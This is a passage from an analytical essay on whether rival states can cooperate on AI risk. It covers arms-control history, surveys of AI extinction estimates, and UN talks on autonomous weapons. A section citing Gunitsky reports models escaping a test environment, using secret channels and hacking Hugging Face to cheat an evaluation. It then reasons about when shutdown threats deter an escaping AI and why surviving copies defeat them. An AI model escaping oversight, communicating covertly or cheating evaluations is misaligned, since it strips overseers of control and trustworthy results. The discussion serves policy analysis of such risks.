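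The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch's worry that a veto would protect violators was more reasonable here than in 1946, because the Council's investigation was the only formal way to find out whether a country had cheated.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union set up a secret biological weapons programme, much of it disguised as civilian research, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, who had been second in command of the civilian part of the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.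 With no way to check whether the United States was complying, officials could justify the Soviet programme by citing an American one that did not exist.

The Biological Weapons Convention may have discouraged other countries from developing these weapons, but it failed to restrain the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most to the United States. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI, because countries can hide dangerous work behind legitimate work in data centres that train AI, just as they can in laboratories that make vaccines.

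### What made agreement possible

| Case | Fear at the time | How the parties could check | Cost to the superpowers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Strong in public, weaker among leaders | International ownership and inspection | Very high | No agreement |
| Test ban, 1963 | Strong after Cuba | Mostly from outside the country | Low | Tests moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Moderate | Inspection, mainly of other countries | Low | Nine nuclear states instead of dozens |
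| SALT, 1972 | Moderate | Satellites | Moderate | Fewer launchers than otherwise, more warheads |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Moderate | No inspection | Low if they complied | Large secret Soviet programme |

Fear alone does not explain why the 1946 negotiations failed and later ones succeeded. It most clearly affected timing, since after the Cuban missile crisis the superpowers finished in ten months a test ban negotiation that had dragged on for years. How little the superpowers had to give up explains more, because every agreement signed before 1980 let them keep the weapons they relied on most. But the biological weapons treaty suggests that states can sign an agreement because they give up little and still not comply with it. Compliance also requires some means of checking or a real lack of interest in the weapon.

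Premise 4 is therefore true in a limited sense. A shared danger gave the superpowers a reason to look for agreements, and they accepted those that required them to give up little and that they could mostly verify without admitting each other's inspectors. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI, that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology. But a partial agreement might not be enough for AI. The test ban did not have to prevent nuclear war to be worth having, whereas an agreement that slowed uncontrollable AI without stopping it might only postpone the disaster.

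### Sears on why states neglect threats to humanity

The political scientist Nathan Sears tried to explain why states do so little about dangers that could kill everyone. He started from *survival interdependence*, his term for the idea that each state's survival depends on what other states do, whether or not it recognises this. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he argued that traditional ways of protecting a state, such as war and the balance of power, no longer suit the dangers humans have created. A country could win a nuclear war, for example, and then starve because smoke from burning cities had blocked out the sun.

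Sears (2020) proposed existential security as an alternative to national security. It is meant to protect humankind, rather than a particular state, over many generations through mutual restraint and resilience. A government concerned with national security might build a dangerous AI to keep ahead of its rival, while one concerned with existential security would try to stop both countries from building it. Sears thought treating a threat to humanity as a matter of national security could make the threat worse.

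Sears's dissertation used the theory of *securitisation*. Leaders securitise a danger when they present it as a threat to survival and persuade an audience to accept extraordinary measures, as American leaders did with terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. *Macrosecuritisation* is the same process applied to a threat to humanity. Sears studied states' repeated failure to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival and developed a theory of why macrosecuritisation fails. He found that success or failure depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or were rivals, according to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*. The decision falls to the great powers because there is no world government to act for humanity.

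The failure of 1946 fits Sears's theory well. But the theory risks circularity, because if the great powers agree that a threat calls for extraordinary action, macrosecuritisation has already largely succeeded. Explaining the result requires measuring their rivalry separately and beforehand. The test ban and SALT then become awkward cases, since the superpowers were bitter rivals when they signed both. The theory can accommodate them if these agreements were too modest to count as extraordinary action. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) apparently takes that view, stating that no attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. It also finds the existing explanations for these failures disparate and ad hoc.

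If Sears is right, premise 4 is weakest between hostile great powers, where the argument needs it most. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) suggests a way round this, arguing that the approach can succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked in roughly this way, because American and Soviet leaders did not have to care about humanity to prefer fewer nuclear powers.

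### Who would act for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023) warn in *Existential security* that the language of saving humanity can justify a dangerous concentration of power. They expect a "global security elite" from the countries that already dominate the world to decide what threatens humanity and which emergency measures the threat requires. They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and close, like an invading army, whereas a risk may be a remote possibility, so emergency powers against risks have no obvious limit. Their most extreme example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they say leads to surveillance of the whole planet.

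Events in the 1940s give their worry some support. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international atomic authority to be American in practice, and the United States and its allies did dominate the United Nations. In 1949 the American military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. Even Bertrand Russell, who later launched the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, called for the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace.

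The criticism applies much more to the central control over AI reproduction that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want than to agreements like the test ban. Central control would give enormous power to whoever exercised it, while the test ban created no world authority and gave nobody emergency powers. Hobson and Corry's argument is therefore a good reason to prefer limited agreements between states, but it doesn't show that the danger is exaggerated. Leaving AI to a few companies and governments could also concentrate power.

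### How far the nuclear comparison carries over

Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between AI and the early bomb, and most of them make cooperation harder. Governments owned the bomb, whereas private companies develop most AI and make money from it. AI is useful almost everywhere, and more countries can build it than could build the early bomb. A test explosion or a missile is easier to detect than a dangerous program. After Hiroshima, the danger from the bomb was also much easier to see than the danger from AI is.

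Their point about strategic value is less obvious. Once a country can destroy any attacker even after a nuclear strike, more bombs add little to its security. Both sides already had enough, so they could accept a freeze like SALT. Nobody knows of a similar point at which a country has enough AI, so a freeze might leave whichever country is behind permanently weaker. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe expected cooperation to be easier than in 1946 in one respect, because they thought the great powers' interests were less opposed and the powers knew more about each other. That is harder to believe after several more years of rivalry between the United States and China.

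In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) doubts that nuclear theory can help with AI that escapes control. Unlike a state, a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) has no territory, population or industry that an enemy could hold hostage. Gunitsky cites a July 2026 incident in which models escaped from an OpenAI test environment, communicating through secret channels and breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. He argues that the threat of being switched off deters an AI only if it anticipates the punishment and values its own continuity.

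The threat of deletion can deter an AI from escaping if its operators are likely enough to catch it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the AI has a 50% chance of achieving its goal if it obeys, a 90% chance if it escapes unnoticed, and no chance if its operators catch and delete it. Obeying is then the better plan if they have more than about a 44% chance of catching it. But if there is a 60% chance that another copy survives and carries on with the same 90% chance of success, the threat no longer works, because escaping gives the AI a 54% chance of success even if its operators are certain to catch it.

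Gunitsky is therefore largely right about AI that can copy itself freely. An AI that operators can reliably contain may be deterrable even without a survival instinct, if it has a goal that deletion would defeat. But having such a goal is also dangerous, because it gives the AI a reason to disable the off switch.

The history of arms control is still relevant despite these doubts, because it concerns relations between states, and states can still be deterred from building a dangerous AI. Zweibelson (2026) argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* that conventional strategic frameworks cannot contain or manage artificial general intelligence. Even if that is true, people decide whether to build such a system before it exists. The lack of collateral does make failing to agree more dangerous. The superpowers could still deter each other after the Baruch Plan collapsed, but states would have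 no similar fallback against an AI that nobody controlled.

Gunitsky finds a closer comparison in relations between governments and their armies. A government that gives its generals enough power to defeat an enemy also gives them enough to overthrow it. Many autocrats respond by promoting loyal officers over competent ones, splitting up the command and restricting communication between units. This lowers the risk of a coup but makes the army worse at fighting. Gunitsky compares these measures to keeping an AI in a restricted test environment, which makes it safer by limiting what it can do.

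The comparison between AI and generals supports the case for preventing major war better than the nuclear comparison does. A ruler who faces no foreign enemy can keep a loyal but ineffective army, while one who expects an invasion has to give competent generals more freedom. Similarly, a government at peace can accept slower and more restricted AI. Unlike generals planning a coup, however, an AI might not need thousands of people to obey it. On the other hand, developers can test an AI thousands of times and then alter it, which no government can do to a general.

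### What a handful of cases can prove

The test ban shows that hostile great powers can cooperate over a dangerous technology, and the failure of 1946 shows that a shared danger does not always bring them together. But single cases like these help little in estimating how likely the United States and China are to agree about AI.

Five cases provide little more evidence than one. If the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT count as successes and the other two as failures, the success rate is 60%. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The cases are also not independent, because the same two governments dominated all of them and learned from earlier attempts.

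Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode from 1944 to 1951 as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how leaders formed beliefs and made decisions instead of relying on the outcome. This approach is sensible, but their evidence is much better for the American side because historians have written less about Soviet decisions.

Historians can study only the dangers that humanity survived, so failed cooperation may look safer than it was. The 1946 talks collapsed and no nuclear war followed, but nobody can know how much of that was luck.

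## Surveys of experts and the public

There are no past cases from which to calculate the chance that AI will destroy humanity, so all the quoted figures are opinions. They vary widely, partly because people are answering different questions.

### Researchers and forecasters

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In 2023, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the mean was 16.2% and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Given the 5% median, the mean could be that high only if the half of the researchers who gave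 the larger answers averaged at least 27%. A large group was therefore much more worried than the median researcher.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's organisers note that four differently worded questions produced similar medians, 5% on three and 10% on the other. Grace and colleagues reported in 2025 that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Adding a time limit made little difference. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. Either the researchers expect any catastrophe to come fairly soon, or many of them gave a round number without thinking much about dates.

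Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey and discusses effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics of the movement say this distracts people from present harms such as discrimination. This objection doesn't make the researchers' answers wrong. A more serious problem is that worried people may be more willing to take part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this among several weaknesses of expert surveys. The effect can be very large. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a similar question of people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard, and their mean estimate before the talk was 50.5%.

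The newest forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

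| Pace of AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population, so these experts would presumably give extinction a lower probability. But the question leaves out any loss of control in which few people die.

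These forecasts depend heavily on the pace of AI progress, which experts may have underestimated. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. Less than a year later, OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This is a reason to give more weight to the second row of the table, though one early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

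Estimates are much higher in surveys that cover smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, 272 international experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But according to *New paper*, a summary of the study, a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

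The same experts chose their three main concerns in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 27% of the experts chose them. This gives some support to the idea that AI will make conflict worse, but it is far from a consensus.

### The estimates of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. A colleague had just resigned with a warning about superintelligence. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considered current risks low and was describing a future without proper safeguards. If so, the figure is partly a warning about what could happen if developers don't improve their precautions.

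A 10% risk over ten years, or about 1% a year, is still far above the panel's forecasts. The median expert's forecast of 10% by 2100, which already assumes rapid progress, is equivalent to about 0.14% a year and is for a much less deadly event.

The news set off what Gunitsky calls a "bidding war" over the odds of doom. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected several estimates. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said 10% to 20% in August, Elon Musk about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 10% to 25%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, thought doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

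These people do not all mean the same thing by "doom". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei estimating the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That could include a collapse from which people eventually recovered, so his range and Hubinger's figure look closer than they are.

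### Whether the numbers mean anything

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that most people treat a figure for existential risk from Anthropic's head of alignment science as an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gunitsky similarly distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where there are no cases from which to work them out. Quoting a percentage as if the odds were known, as in a lottery, creates an illusion of precision. Hinton agrees that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

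Estimates of the risk from asteroids rest on better evidence. Astronomers have tracked about 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that one hits the earth in the next century. Sceptics can check that estimate against the orbits, but they can only dispute the reasoning behind Hubinger's.

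The usual reply is that the numbers are degrees of belief, and that people still have to make decisions based on what they believe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that no objective probability of doom is available, but treats expert estimates as important inputs to policy. Gunitsky doesn't object to the figures when they are read as degrees of belief, and thinks even tiny odds would deserve attention because the consequences are so large. A government that refuses to name a figure still has to judge the risk, because if it rejects a safety measure as too expensive, it is acting as if the danger is too small to justify the cost.

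How much the exact risk estimate matters depends on how expensive the proposed policy is. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agreement would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the risk is 5%, the agreement saves 40 million of today's 8 billion people on average. If the risk is 0.05%, it saves 400,000. An inspection scheme costing $10 billion would cost $250 per life saved at the higher risk and $25,000 at the lower, which is cheap in both cases. A halt to AI development costing $10 trillion would cost $250,000 or $25 million per life saved, and the second figure is more than governments normally pay. People whose risk estimates differ a hundredfold can therefore agree on inexpensive precautions, but the case for drastic ones depends on whose estimate is right.

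Discussion doesn't seem to settle disagreements about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together sceptics and people concerned about AI, whose estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points. Neither group moved much towards the other. The organisers also looked for near-term events that might resolve the dispute, but expected one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

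Even if experts agreed, that would not prove the danger is real. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 language models. Their median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the researchers' answers. But Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written, including published surveys. Human experts also read each other's estimates and rely on many of the same arguments, so a thousand similar answers may be much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones.

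### What the American public wants

Many Americans share the experts' concern. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. Neither question measured how likely respondents thought this was, so someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably have said yes to both.

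The polls also find support for strong measures. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports majority support for Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's AI pause bill, which would also ban superintelligence.

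But people who support a pause may prefer another option. When Quinnipiac University offered four options, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

These polls also cover what the United States should do, rather than whether it should sign a treaty with China. The nearest evidence on working with rivals concerns relations with China in general. EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Americans of both parties want to avoid a war, but that Democrats favour cooperation while Republicans want to keep the American advantage. Preventing major war is therefore popular whatever people think about AI, but people disagree on whether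 cooperation or strength is the better way to do it.

### A danger to all or a race

Advocates of cooperation hope that people who see AI as a danger to all humanity will want to work with rivals. Their opponents expect talk of a race to make people less willing to do so. None of the polls discussed here tested these claims properly, by randomly assigning people to see AI described as a shared danger, as a race, or in neither way, then asking all of them about the same treaty. Such a test would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points.

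The polls suggest that support for caution depends on the drawbacks mentioned in the question. Quinnipiac University found that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Respondents to the Politico poll were split when slowing down meant potentially falling behind other countries. The questions differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. If fear of falling behind explains the difference, an agreement that also slowed China might be more popular than a pause by the United States alone, provided people believed China would comply.

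Mentioning China doesn't seem to be enough to make people favour a race. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 80% of voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. But the question included a benefit of caution and no drawback. America's New Majority Project, a partisan polling group, found that Americans were more likely to see Chinese leadership in AI, rather than rapid American development, as the greater danger. It concluded that the threat of Chinese leadership can weaken support for restrictions, although only a minority still preferred rapid development.

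Americans' desire to lead in AI also seems weaker than politicians' speeches might suggest. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, while 22% thought it not too important or not important at all.

The kind of AI threat people fear may matter as much as how strongly they fear it. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Premise 4 applies best to the second fear, because an AI that nobody controls threatens every country. Someone with the first fear may be thinking of a foreign army, and could conclude that their own country needs better AI.

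### Opinion in China

Public data on how Chinese people view AI treaties are much scarcer, and surveys on relations with the United States are only a rough substitute. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* found that 61% of respondents wanted China to combine friendly cooperation with limiting American power, 23% wanted only cooperation and 15% wanted only to limit American power. Respondents who thought the United States had the stronger economy were more likely to favour cooperation (32%), while those who thought China's was stronger were more likely to favour limiting American power (25%). If attitudes to AI follow the same pattern, support for an agreement could fall in whichever country the public believes is ahead.

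The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), whose main survey had 2,506 respondents, also found that the Chinese public sees the United States as a threat, but one China could cooperate with. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports support for trade with the United States despite a belief that it is trying to contain China. These results make cooperation look possible, but limits on AI would require each country to give something up, while trade obviously benefits both. Chinese respondents may also be cautious about criticising their government's policies.

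### From opinion to policy

Governments don't necessarily do what voters tell pollsters they want. International control of the atomic bomb was popular in 1946 but failed. A voter who supports an AI ban may choose a candidate for other reasons. Respondents to the poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) also had little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI.

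In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows that a government can restrict AI without cooperating with other governments.

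Foreign-policy experts are more pessimistic about agreements between states. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked 350 of them how the world would govern AI by 2035. More than 80% expected governance to be fragmented. They thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely route to binding rules, but still unlikely. In CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 70% said a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, while 53% said a US-China conflict would fragment it further.

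## Proposed agreements on AI in warfare

The record on military AI gives these experts some reason for pessimism. By December 2026 no binding treaty dealt specifically with AI in warfare. The broadest proposals would outlaw war altogether, while the narrowest would keep people in charge of nuclear launches. The United States and China had jointly accepted little beyond the narrowest kind.

### Outlawing war

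The broadest plan comes from Draper (2020), in *Optimising Peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*. Draper is concerned that a state might use a superintelligence to fight for world domination, or that a superintelligence might fight for it on its own behalf. The first kind of war could turn into the second, since a superintelligence built for conquest would already have weapons it could use against its owners.

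Countries that joined Draper's treaty would formally give up declaring war. They would also try to end existing conflicts, including civil wars that might spread and frozen conflicts like the one between the two Koreas. The treaty is also meant to stop countries from attacking a rival that is about to build a superintelligence. It has the practical advantage that nobody would have to define an autonomous weapon or inspect a data centre. If states obeyed the treaty, it would prevent any war that depends on a deliberate decision to attack, regardless of what AI could do.

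The UN Charter already requires member states to refrain from using force, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Draper acknowledges this, but calls the Charter "at best a workaround to war" that lacks the symbolic power of a universal peace treaty. Symbolic power is probably not what is missing. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 renounced war in plain and solemn terms. Germany, Italy and Japan joined it, and all three began wars of conquest within eleven years.

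A ban on declaring war would change even less. Draper himself notes that states hardly ever declare war any more, yet he counts about 30 million deaths in the larger conflicts since 1946. Governments that attack usually claim to be defending themselves, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would surely make the same claim.

An invasion would obviously breach the treaty, but other breaches would be harder to identify. Draper points out that cyberattacks that badly damage an economy do not usually count as armed attacks in law. The treaty also does not address Fearon's problem that a rising state can't guarantee how it will behave once it is stronger. And if states did give up attacking AI projects, they would lose the threat that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on, and would need some other assurance that nobody was building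 a superintelligence for conquest.

Draper accepts that the treaty could not deal with groups other than states, but suggests that it might influence a superintelligence that makes its own decisions. That seems optimistic, because an AI with no regard for human interests would have no obvious reason to respect a treaty between humans.

The treaty remains an academic proposal. Draper hoped that governments would take it up after a breakthrough in fusion energy, which he expected between about 2025 and 2035, much as the Baruch Plan followed the first use of nuclear fission. In December 2022 an American laboratory produced a fusion reaction that released more energy than its lasers had delivered, but no peace conference followed. Although this was only an experiment, it suggests that a scientific advance doesn't make rivals trust each other.

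### Autonomous weapons

Limits on autonomous weapons have come much closer to becoming law. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that has 128 members and allows new protocols on particular weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on a draft about lethal autonomous weapons systems.

The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A weapon still counts if a person chose the type of target beforehand. The draft prohibits weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, and any use whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Existing laws of war already forbid most of this. The draft's more original part is a list of what states should do with the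 weapons that remain legal:

- They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- They should make sure that a person can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- They should prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement, including by learning while in use.
- They should keep it under a responsible chain of human command.

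These limits could reduce the danger of a flash war between automated forces. If each side's weapons could make only 20 attacks before a person had to renew their permission, an accidental clash would stop after at most 40 attacks unless someone chose to continue it. The rule on learning would also restrict the kind of AI that worries Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, at least on the battlefield. An army could still retrain its weapons between missions to be deadlier, provided it checked that the new version was legal.

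Each state would do this checking itself. The draft calls for governments to review the legality of their own weapons and set up "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, but it provides no inspectors. Inspection would be difficult anyway, because a drone that needs permission to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could remove that requirement. Inspectors would need to examine the code. At the end of the experts' final session, Turkey said for the record that nothing in their report should require countries to share source code or training data, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

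Armies also have a strong military reason to break such rules. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its operator, the drone can carry on only if it doesn't need the operator's permission to attack. A side that was losing a war because of jamming could secretly remove the restriction in an afternoon.

### What counts as human control

Most of the debate has been about how much control a person must have over an attack. Suppose an operator sends 50 drones to destroy any tanks they find in a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours. The operator has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, but nobody approves the individual attacks.

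If human control means approving each attack, the operator doesn't control these drones. The GGE's draft instead calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which could allow the drones if the operator can call them off and foresee their effects. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the chair of the talks asked whether people can exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target. Turkey answered that control need not be constant or direct at every phase of a weapon's use.

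There are good arguments for some flexibility. Warships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor couldn't approve each shot quickly enough. Banning these guns would make ships less safe without protecting any civilians. But a rule flexible enough to allow them might also allow drones that hunt people in a city, unless it distinguishes between the two.

In March 2026, United States delegates refused the term "control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many other delegations found this inadequate. Unlike "control", the American phrase describes a commander's state of mind rather than what the commander can do. A commander could launch the 50 drones carefully and in good faith, then discover that a school bus was approaching and have no way to call them back.

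Opponents of the term "human control" argue that it does not appear in existing laws of war. Pakistan replied that the new safeguards should be judged by whether they meet present dangers, not by whether old treaties contain the words. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the chair moved human control from the part of the draft that restates existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. The move matters because new duties would bind only the states that accept them, whereas existing law binds states whatever they think of the draft.

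Even the draft's supporters saw gaps in it. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack human control, because the draft directed states to ensure control but did not clearly prohibit weapons that made it impossible. It also asked the GGE to restore a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it.

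The experts' final report, adopted in September 2026, instead weakened the safeguards. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the report. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", along with references to traceability and explainability. Without inspectors, records of how a weapon chose its target would be the best evidence of a breach, and an army that doesn't have to keep them can plausibly say it doesn't know what went wrong.

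The two delegations also deleted a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. This provision was the most relevant to what happened in Minab, because most of the draft concerns weapons that attack on their own, not software that recommends targets to people. It would have helped there only if the reviewers had had current information and time to use it. The report still says that complying with international law requires human judgement and control.

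### The review conference of November 2026

Outside the CCW, the proposed rules have overwhelming support. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to four. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee called for negotiations on an agreement by 163 votes to five. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States, which has the most powerful armed forces, had voted for the 2023 resolution. General Assembly resolutions are not binding.

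Any of the CCW's 128 members can block a decision. Even if each were 99% likely to accept a text, and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 28%. The members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Peru's ambassador had proposed finishing a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted it finished by 2027.

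Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the talks. Supporters of a treaty first dropped the promise of a protocol and offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" and to the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, the text no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

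The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus. States will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the experts have finished, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, a deadline that the outcome missed.

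The conference's Swiss president called the result a significant step forward. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse" (*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026). Both descriptions are defensible. The experts now have a mandate to write an instrument rather than only discuss its elements, but the same governments can block it again in 2028, and by then they will probably have more autonomous weapons to protect.

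Some observers want to move the negotiations out of the CCW, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did in the 1990s after CCW members agreed only to restrict the mines. More than 160 countries have joined the resulting 1997 treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that a similar treaty could start with many members.

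A treaty banning autonomous weapons might make them less respectable and harder to buy, but it would do little to prevent a major war, because the states most likely to fight one would not join. Even peaceful democracies might leave the treaty if they feared war. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia.

### Nuclear decisions

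Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in a single sentence that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most important commitment the United States and China have made about military AI. It is political rather than legal and does not bind either country's later leaders. It includes no way to verify compliance, and neither government would let the other examine its nuclear command system, because an enemy who understood the system might be able to disable it.

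The commitment may hold anyway, since leaders have little desire to let a machine decide whether to destroy their country. The exception is a government that expects to be killed in a surprise attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on the order to retaliate if Soviet leaders were dead, though it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker. A frightened government could be tempted to automate that step too. To prevent this, Allen and Chan, whom Draper cites, proposed a rule that AI never control a nuclear "dead man's switch".

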